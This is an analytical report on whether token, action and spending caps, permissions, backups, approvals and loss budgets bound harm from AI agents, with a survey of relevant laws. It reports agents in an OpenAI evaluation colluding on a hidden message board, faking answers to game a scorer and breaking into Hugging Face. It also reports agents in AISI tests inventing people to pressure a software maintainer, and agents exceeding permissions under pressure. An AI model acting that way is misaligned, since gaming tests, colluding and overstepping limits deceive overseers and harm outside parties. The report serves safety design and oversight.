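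If a cap cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 1% to 0.1%, the expected yearly loss falls from $100,000 to $10,000. A backup that left the chance at 1% but cut the loss to $1 million would reduce the expected loss by the same amount. The choice between them matters to an operator who couldn't survive losing $10 million, because the cap still leaves a 0.1% yearly chance of that loss and the backup leaves none.

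### The Hugging Face intrusion

The main evidence for this defence comes from an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group METR produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

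OpenAI reported in August that the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked, rather than for answers to the tasks. They had already worked out how to fake the answers, so they were trying to get the scorer to accept the fakes.

OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to participate in the message board. It compared runs by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. As Bouke reads the published figure, participation was about zero at the lowest three of seven settings and rose steadily to about 7% at the highest.

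The difficulty of the task mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators say that some tasks may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

This pattern makes caps look better than they did in the earlier calculation of escape probabilities. That calculation gave every run the same chances, so a cap cut completed tasks and escapes by the same proportion. But if some tasks are impossible, agents finish the possible ones and stop, so the longest runs are mostly attempts at the impossible ones.

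Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per attempt of completing a possible task. It never gives up on an impossible task, and each attempt at one has a 1% chance of ending the run in an unauthorised action. With 200 attempts, 87% of the runs on impossible tasks end that way. A cap of 40 attempts lowers this to 33%, and the agent still completes 98.5% of the possible tasks. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI says that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

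### A correlation from an unusual test

OpenAI's figure doesn't show that a cap would have had this effect, partly because reasoning effort changes how a model works, whereas a cap stops it partway through. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher effort made runs longer on a set of programming problems but barely changed the number of turns on customer-service tasks.

Higher effort can also change what an agent tries. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the existing fix for a programming problem on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at a much higher setting. Lowering a model's effort might therefore prevent some shortcuts that a cap would not, because a high-effort model would take them before reaching the cap.

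The ExploitGym agents also influenced each other. One agent started the board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part. An agent that worked for longer had more time to find a board others had built, even if it would never have started one itself.

METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With that many, even a very low rate for each agent may be too high. If each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board, the chance that at least one does is 86%. A cap that halved each agent's chance would lower the overall chance only to 63%.

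The tests also differed from ordinary use. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the filters, standard instructions and automatic reviewer used in its products. It later found that adding the software and instructions from those products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task more than a hundredfold. Better instructions might therefore achieve as much as a tight cap without reducing the agent's budget.

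Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that had increasingly learned during training to probe its surroundings when the expected tools didn't work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the METR inquiry, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later sold.

A cap on each run would not have covered the work that agents passed to each other. The agent that started the board gave its research on cheating to another agent, which had the same task and a larger budget. Some agents also persuaded others, which had little budget left, to run experiments that could ruin their own task but would teach the group something. This is some evidence that agents near the end of their budgets take more risks, although here the risk was mostly to their own scores.

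The closest thing to a test of ending runs early happened by chance. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main attack coordinators METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR doesn't know why those runs ended, and it attributes part of the fall to the attack's failure to reveal anything useful about the scorer. By the time those runs stopped, agents had been running code on Hugging Face's servers since the previous afternoon.

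### No violations in 840 runs

A controlled experiment on reasoning effort found no forbidden actions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents*, gave two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, 14 kinds of simulated office work, such as processing refunds and sorting bug reports. The instructions asked for a score of 100% on a measure of completed work, but each job included one or two items that nobody could complete honestly. The agent was supposed to set those items aside, which left it with a score of 80% to 90%. It also had a tool that its instructions forbade it to use, which would have raised the score to 100% in two of the three variants of each job.

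Terra did every variant six times at low effort and six at maximum effort, and Sol did every variant four times at each setting, for a total of 840 runs. Neither model called the forbidden tool.

The result still allows for a low rate of violations. For each group of 84 Terra runs with the same effort and variant, the highest violation rate $p$ that fits the data at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{84} = 0.05$$

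so $p$ is 3.5%. For each group of 56 Sol runs, it is 5.2%. A rate of 7%, like the highest one for the message board, would almost certainly have shown up. A much lower rate might not have. If agents used the forbidden tool once in 1,000 runs, there would be a 43% chance of seeing no violations in 840. A company that ran such an agent 10,000 times a day would then have about ten violations a day.

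This result and OpenAI's can both be true because the agents were in very different situations. Xu and Wu's agents had an approved way to deal with an impossible item, and they had at most 20 rounds of tool use, or 32 in a few cases. ExploitGym agents with an impossible task had no legitimate way to succeed, and some of them worked for days. The office jobs also involved little reasoning, even at maximum effort. Terra typically used 408 reasoning tokens in a maximum-effort run and 72 in a low-effort one.

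Ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the difference. Xu and Wu stated the prohibition plainly, but METR found that the ExploitGym agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Bouke suggests that the office software made a violation impossible by blocking the forbidden tool. But Xu and Wu say that nothing enforced the rule and that no agent tried to break it.

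Higher effort did lead the agents to investigate more. The share of Terra runs in which the agent looked up how its score was calculated rose from 48% to 73% when the forbidden tool worked but its benefit was hidden, and from 39% to 79% when the tool had no benefit. The agents did not use this information to cheat. Xu and Wu think effort is more likely to affect behavior where rules are implicit, out of date or in conflict with the agent's incentives.

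Agents in other tests have broken rules they had seen. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which gives agents realistic office work, the text of the rule had appeared in the agent's tool results in 99.1% of 1,016 violations. Agents most often broke a rule by using a procedure meant for exceptions after the normal one had failed. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that agents rarely broke a rule immediately. They did so when the task was urgent and they had seen repeated signs that they couldn't finish it otherwise. When the task wasn't urgent, an agent that was equally stuck refused to continue.

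These findings support shorter runs, but a cap might still stop a run too late. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arrange healthcare on behalf of patients. Among the runs that achieved everything the patient needed, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't. The median first violation came 42% of the way through a run, or around step 34 of 80, and in 35% of the runs it came in the first third. A cap of about 60 steps would leave enough room for the average rule-abiding run, but it would probably have allowed most of the first violations too.

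### Time to notice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour from another company's model. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

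In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

Like OpenAI, AISI had turned off the developers' filters, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access. The task was hard, and errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This is consistent with agents exceeding their permitted limits when they are stuck, but AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. The report doesn't compare runs with different budgets, so we can't tell from it whether a tighter cap would have helped.

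The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, when a security alert led AISI to stop every run within an hour. A rate limit would have reduced how much the agents could do before the alert, but slowing an agent down helps only if someone is watching and responds.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside the company's research systems. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company did not learn of the later break-in until a week after it happened.

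Better monitoring would make rate limits more useful. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause it if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An agent that takes ten actions a minute can take 600 in that hour, but only 60 if it is limited to one a minute. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An hour's delay is short compared with an attack that takes days, but too long to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

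### Token budgets and long attacks

Some attacks are so long that an agent can't finish them on a small budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model AISI tested could complete it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so models can complete tasks about seven times as long with twenty times as many tokens.

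Whether an operator can use this depends on how many tokens the agent's ordinary work takes. The small test-fixing job described earlier used 22,800 tokens, so its operator could allow a hundred times as many and stay below 2.5 million. But the test runs on long software projects averaged 27.2 million tokens. Token use varies widely between runs, so a cap that let most of those runs finish would have to be well above 30 million, which would also allow an attempt at The Last Ones.

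Extra tokens help with only some kinds of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports substantial gains in cybersecurity, mathematics and some software work, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. AISI found that every model stopped improving on HealthBench, a medical test, within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

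Even where extra tokens help, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens. A cap above that number does little to limit what a model can achieve.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A spending cap that blocks a long attack today may allow the same attack next year, because the computation it needs gets cheaper. Let $\theta_0$ be what the attack costs now, $B$ the cap, and $r$ the factor by which the cost falls each year. After $t$ years the attack costs $\theta_0/r^t$, so the cap stops blocking it when

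$$t = \frac{\ln(\theta_0/B)}{\ln r}$$

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared results on six benchmarks over three years. It found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The table applies these rates to an attack that costs $1,000 today and an operator with a $100 cap.

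| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of the attack after one year | Time until the $100 cap allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | $111 | 12.6 months |
| 40-fold | $25 | 7.5 months |
| 900-fold | $1.11 | 4.1 months |

Costs may fall at a different rate for attacks, since most benchmarks test tasks that are much shorter. Epoch AI also warns that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. But in February 2026, its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* still described the cost of reaching a given level of capability as falling fast.

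Long attempts are already affordable. At the Opus 5.5 price for reading text, 30 million tokens cost $120 before any discount for repeated material, so four attempts of that size would fit within Anthropic's lowest standard monthly cap of $500. The cost can be much lower. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of tests by AISI and Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 and a maximum of $60 for runs with a budget of 50 million tokens.

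A token cap doesn't depend on prices, but it restricts models less as they become able to do more with the same number of tokens. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its hacking tests, which would take a person up to 12 hours. The two-hour estimate for that budget comes from a trend fitted across several models, and individual models can do much better.

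Operators also raise caps when they give agents longer jobs. Anyone who relies on a cap to block a long attack therefore needs to test what current models can do within it, and test again after each new model or cap increase.

### Which severe harms become less likely

Caps do most to prevent severe harm when the harm takes many difficult steps and the agent has to carry out most of them itself, as in breaking into a well-defended network. If such an attack needs at least 500 actions, a cap of 400 rules it out. But if every action is equally risky, lowering the cap from 500 to 400 makes a deletion that takes one command only about a fifth less likely.

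A cap can also prevent harm from an agent that breaks rules only after a long series of failures, if it ends the run before that point. It gives much less protection against an agent that breaks a rule early or already has permission to do something destructive.

A cap also gives little protection once someone has shared a working attack. Early on 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it on the message board, and hundreds of others switched to it.

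## Which limits do reduce the severity of a single action?

The most an agent can lose in one step is the loss from the worst action available to it. If $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take and $L(a)$ is the loss from action $a$, the largest possible loss is

$$L_{\max} = \max_{a \in A} L(a)$$

A cap lowers the severity of the worst single action only if that action needs more of the capped resource than the cap allows. Narrow permissions lower it by removing actions from $A$, the set of actions the agent can take. Payment limits, delays and backups leave the agent able to act but reduce the loss when it does.

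Suppose an agent orders stock for an online shop. It can delete the shop's database, which would cost $2 million to rebuild, and it can pay suppliers from an account that holds $300,000. The table shows what happens as the shop adds one limit at a time.

| Limit added | Worst single action | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Deleting the database | $2,000,000 |
| Cap of ten actions a day | Deleting the database | $2,000,000 |
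| Separate backup that costs $20,000 to restore | Emptying the account | $300,000 |
| Payment limit of $5,000 per payment | Deleting the database | $20,000 |
| No permission to delete | Making a wrong payment | $5,000 |

Each limit covers one way of causing a loss, so the maximum loss is then whatever the next-worst way could cause. The cap did nothing when the shop added it, but once no single action can cost more than $5,000, the cap limits losses to $50,000 a day.

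The calculation covers only the actions the shop listed. If the agent can also email the customer database to a stranger, the true maximum may be far above $5,000, and neither the backup nor the payment limit would reduce it.

### Permissions

Security engineers try to give each program only the access its job needs, a principle called *least privilege*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents through limits that include which tools an agent can see, the recipient or amount in each request, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent.

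The same tool can be harmless or ruinous depending on the details of the agent's request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. An agent that looks after a website may need to change how many copies of a program are running, but setting the number to zero takes the website down. The paper's rules let the agent change the number but not set it to zero. They also forbid it to delete programs, though it can propose a deletion for a person to review.

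Kubernetes enforces these rules itself, so the agent can't avoid them by bypassing the software that normally checks its requests. But the rules apply only to the agents' own accounts. An agent that found a credential with wider access, as one did at PocketOS, could escape them. The design therefore also keeps passwords and tokens where the agent can't read them. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well any of this works.

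The best evidence that access matters comes from Bouke's audit of 22 incidents, most of them from developers' own tests. In 20 of them, the agent's environment let an action take effect outside the agent's permitted scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sealed environment. In 19 of the 22, an environment that should have been isolated had an open connection to other networks.

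These counts don't tell us how often boundaries fail. People write incident reports after something has gone wrong, so the reports seldom mention attempts that a boundary blocked. Some of the safety tests that Bouke reviewed do count blocked attempts, and two recorded many of them. In one, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. In the other, a model made such attempts in 82% of runs, and they took effect in 41%.

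Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing access that it needs. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions. Operators also can't rely on agents to avoid powerful tools they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) let eleven models choose between tools when a less powerful one was enough for the job. Most sometimes used more access than they needed, and they did so more often after a tool had failed. Removing an unnecessary tool is therefore safer than telling the agent not to use it.

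Several agents can also combine permissions that look safe separately, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines. If one agent can read customer records and another can email anyone, the two together can leak the records. Tighter permissions reduce these risks but block some legitimate work, since what a task will require is often unclear in advance.

### Order limits in securities trading

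Stockbrokers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed, because trading software can place thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires an aggregate limit, which rejects any order that would take a customer's or the broker's running total past a preset threshold. It also requires order-by-order checks, a form of per-action limit, which reject any order with an unreasonable price or size.

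The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, an American broker, lost its money through a huge number of small trades. In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program used to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the code that tracked how much of the order was filled and hadn't retested the program.

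On 1 August the old program processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to the market for each one. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, averaging about 100 shares each, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The loss averaged about $115 a trade, so a limit on the size of each order wouldn't have helped.

An aggregate limit would have reduced Knight Capital's loss. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits. A rate limit on orders would also have reduced the loss, because this was a harm of scale that grew with the number of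 orders.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this single entry created a $444 billion order across 349 stocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The one figure the trader checked on the screen looked like the expected $58 million because a price feed was down and the software had multiplied the number of units by minus one.

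A cap of one entry a day would have allowed this order. Citigroup had per-action limits, but they applied to each stock, not to the whole basket. With a limit of $2 billion a stock, a basket of 349 stocks could total $698 billion. These limits still stopped $248 billion of the order, but $196 billion went through to the next system. A limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled the whole order, and Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit in place since 2013.

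Citigroup later set a limit of $4 billion per basket in London and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The basket limit would still allow an order 69 times larger than the trader intended. It may need to be that high, because the client trade behind that morning's order had exposed Citigroup to more than $1 billion. A per-action limit has to leave room for the largest legitimate action, so it can't block a mistake that turns a small order into a large but plausible one.

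Rate limits helped at Citigroup after its trading software split the entry into many smaller orders. The software suspended $163 billion of these orders, and a limit on the rate of messages caused 226 of the suspensions. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock after a large price move, did less than it could have because Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and hadn't reviewed the change.

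Regulators still find limits that are too loose or incomplete. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, exempted some types of order or failed to consider separate controls together. An agent's payment limit can fail in the same ways. If the limit is $5,000 per payment, for example, an agent can split a $50,000 purchase into ten payments, so the operator also needs a limit on the total.

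### Delay and backups

Citigroup's $48 million loss was much smaller than the order because the software was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. When the trader cancelled the order after about 14 minutes, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached the software.

The delay helped because the trader happened to look at a risk report and saw that something was wrong. The team covering for the usual monitors received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate any of them. Another team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its warning email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

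Software can delay an agent's deletion, payment or publication so that a person can cancel it before it takes effect. The delay must be longer than the time people need to notice the problem, and the agent must not be able to shorten it. For example, an agent with permission to empty the recycle bin can make a recoverable deletion permanent. Some actions lose their value if delayed, such as blocking an attacker who is already inside a network.

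Backups reduce the loss from an action that has already taken effect. After a deletion, a company pays to restore the data and loses only what it recorded after the last copy. If a shop takes 1,000 orders a day and copies its database every night, it can lose up to 1,000 orders in a deletion. If it copies the database every hour, it can lose up to about 42, assuming orders arrive evenly.

A backup gives this protection only if the agent can't delete it too. The company also needs to practise restoring it, so that it finds out before an emergency whether the copy is complete. Backups protect less well against slow damage. If an agent corrupts a few records a day and the company keeps copies for 30 days, every copy may contain errors by the time anyone notices. Backups also don't prevent or reverse the disclosure of data.

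### Approval by a person

Many agents ask a person for approval before taking a risky step. If the person says yes, the loss is as large as it would have been had the agent not asked, so approval mainly makes severe harm less likely. If a reviewer catches a share $r$ of dangerous requests, the chance that one goes through falls from $p$ to $p(1-r)$. The available evidence suggests that $r$ can be very low, in which case approval gives little protection.

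Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company used these results to support an automatic checker that it sells as part of its product. The checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including all but six of those the testers had refused. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so engineers might be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

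Reviewers of real code also seem to become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they left 22% fewer comments. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, and approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

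Part of the problem is that people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't include an explanation of what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions.

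Similarly, a Citigroup trader's order produced 711 warnings in a window that showed only 18 at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority says that 65 of them were blocks that a trader couldn't override. The trader overrode the rest without scrolling through them, then clicked OK on a final screen that gave the order's value as about $196 billion.

People should find it easier to take approval requests seriously if they receive fewer of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then refuses the most dangerous ones, allows low-risk ones automatically and asks a person about the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user could undo the action. Podala Narasimha proposes tying each approval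 to one exact command and making it expire, so that an agent couldn't get approval for a harmless command and use it for another.

### A budget measured in losses

Knight needed a limit on the total and Citigroup needed one on a single entry. A budget that counts possible losses instead of tokens or actions could provide both. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes such a system for a *fleet*, a group of agents that work for the same organisation.

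Suppose one of these agents wants to place a $15,000 order with a supplier. The system handles the request in four steps:

1. Software outside the agent's control identifies the type of action from the tool and the address the request would go to. It ignores the agent's own description. If it can't identify the type, it uses the most expensive one that might match.
2. The software estimates how much of the money the company would still lose after any refund, cancellation or other recovery. In Mohammadi's simulation, the charge is high enough to cover this loss 95% of the time, which works out at 52% of the order's value, or $7,800.
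3. It checks that the charge fits within what remains of the budgets for the agent, its workflow and the whole organisation. If any of them is too small, it refuses the order or asks someone with authority to approve an exception.
4. If the charge fits, the software reserves that amount before placing the order. It returns the reservation if the agent cancels.

If every charge is at least as large as the loss that follows, total losses can't exceed the budget. This is the earlier condition on harm per unit of resource, with each dollar of budget allowing at most one dollar of harm. The budget also limits the severity of a single action, because the software blocks any action whose charge exceeds what remains.

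Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 on an order and had its own rate limit. The agents bought independently for most of the simulated day, but then an alert about rising prices briefly made each of them 100 times as likely to buy. On average, the company could recover 75% of an order's value.

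Losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs with only the per-agent checks, even though every order was within its limit, and in none of the 300 with the shared budget. The table converts the average results for different fleet sizes into dollars.

| Number of agents | Average loss with per-agent checks only | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the $250,000 tolerance | About $120,000 |
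| 50 | $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million, or 9.7 times | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million, or 48 times | About $120,000 |

The losses under the budget stayed near $120,000 because the charge for each order was about twice the average loss. Each $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the $250,000 budget, so the budget allows 32 orders. The company loses a quarter of each order on average, or $3,750, which comes to $120,000 over 32 orders.

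Splitting a purchase into smaller orders didn't get around the budget. An attacker could move $1.5 million past the per-agent checks this way, but only $459,000 past the budget. The budget also worked better than stopping all the agents once their observed losses reached $250,000. When loss reports were delayed, losses under that rule reached 2.2 times the tolerance.

The budget also blocked a lot of useful work. It allowed only 14% of the orders agents wanted to place during the price alert. Once the money ran out, later orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget to $500,000 allowed more orders, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

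### Setting the right price

These results come from a simulation in which Mohammadi knew the distribution of losses and set the charges accordingly. When the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When they were four times too high, the agents could carry out only 5% of their proposed purchases by value. Operators would notice blocked purchases quickly, but they might not notice that charges were too low until after a large loss.

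A price that is correct for one order can also be too low when many agents order at once. In another test, the alert that made agents buy also reduced the share of the money the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. The software kept charging the old price, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Mohammadi suggests raising charges when the software detects that many agents are reacting to the same event, but in the simulation this helped only if detection was almost immediate.

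Agents probably do react in the same way in practice. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In one test, researchers had planted malicious instructions where agents working on different tasks would read them. On average, 84% of the agents that read the same instruction took the same outside action, such as sending a message or making a payment.

Rare disasters are especially hard to price. Each action by the agent in the earlier calculation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million. The loss is zero more than 95% of the time, so a charge set at the 95th percentile of losses would be zero, and the agent could repeat the action forever without using any of its budget.

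Mohammadi notes that the system could use a different measure, such as *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Here that is

$$\frac{0.00001 \times \$10{,}000{,}000}{0.05} = \$2{,}000$$

If the software charges $2,000 per action, a $250,000 budget allows 125 actions, any one of which could still lose $10 million. The budget would guarantee a limit on losses only if the software charged the full $10 million for each action, but that exceeds the budget, so the software would never allow the action. An operator has to decide for each rare disaster whether to forbid the action that could cause it or accept some chance of it.

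Some losses have no obvious dollar value. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for harms such as data exposure and lost service, but someone would still have to decide how many units of exposure a leaked medical record should use up.

### Earlier work on side effects

AI researchers met the same measurement problem when they tried to train systems to avoid unnecessary damage. In their 2017 work on *low-impact AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalising a system for how much the world differs from what it would have been if nobody had switched the system on. This requires a measure that counts a broken vase but ignores harmless changes, such as the movement of air around a robot.

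In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises a system for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. A robot that breaks a vase receives a penalty because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. Moving the vase incurs little penalty, since the robot can move it back.

*Attainable utility preservation*, introduced in 2019, instead measures how an action changes the system's ability to pursue a set of other goals. The penalty for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is proportional to

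$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the system could do at goal $i$ after taking the action, and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is how well it could do after taking no action. Breaking the vase would change the system's ability to achieve any goal that involves the vase.

These methods reduced side effects in small simulated worlds, but their results depend on which situations or goals the designer includes and how much weight each one gets. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a customer database both make one file unrecoverable. To make a method treat losing the database as worse, the designer has to supply much the same information needed to set how much of an irreversibility budget each action uses.

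A penalty also differs from a budget because a large enough reward can outweigh it, while a budget blocks the action however much the agent would gain. Companies may also find money easier to measure than general impact, since they can compare the predicted loss on an order with the refund they receive. They have no similar figure to compare with a prediction of the harm done when an agent falsely accuses someone of murder.

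## Could caps satisfy a legal duty to bound an AI system's operation?

Under a bounded-operation requirement, a developer would have to state limits on what an AI system can do and show that they hold. The developer of a purchasing agent might state that the agent can't spend more than $5,000 in one payment, then let an inspector watch the bank refuse a payment of $5,001. The developer could also state, and just as easily show, that the agent uses at most 2 million tokens a day.

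Whether the second statement would satisfy the law depends on what the limits must restrict. A token quota would probably satisfy a general duty to limit "operation". It would not satisfy a duty to limit the harm a system can do, because a token count doesn't show how much harm one payment or deletion could cause. American stockbrokers already have a duty of this more specific kind under Rule 15c3-5, which requires them to check the size of each order before it reaches an exchange.

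### Laws and bills in late 2026

None of the main American AI laws requires bounds on an AI system's operation. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, comes closest. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If a developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

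SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. If a company's framework promised that no agent could control a power station without a person's approval, the company would have to keep that promise. But the framework could instead promise a token quota, or set no limit on operation at all. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that presented a quota as proof that its model couldn't cause a catastrophe would be taking a legal risk.

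New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought it close to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two laws require as identical.

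An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act says that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in operating limits that the system can't override. The passage doesn't say what those limits should restrict, and it explains the Act's binding articles without adding a legal duty.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, uses similar language for a different purpose. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to developing new models.

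These would be bounds on development. A company could comply by limiting the computation it uses to build its next model, and still sell an agent that can delete a customer's records. SAFE would also require models to meet government safety standards, which might one day include limits on operation. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Two rival bills rely on testing before release. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the MONITOR Act would require government approval for each advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and warning signs of it, such as a system's ability to deceive people or modify its own functions (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). A cap couldn't satisfy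 that ban, because a system that can deceive people can still do so on a small budget.

### How the laws define grave harm

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes "arising from a single incident". The first is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the second is more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

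- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

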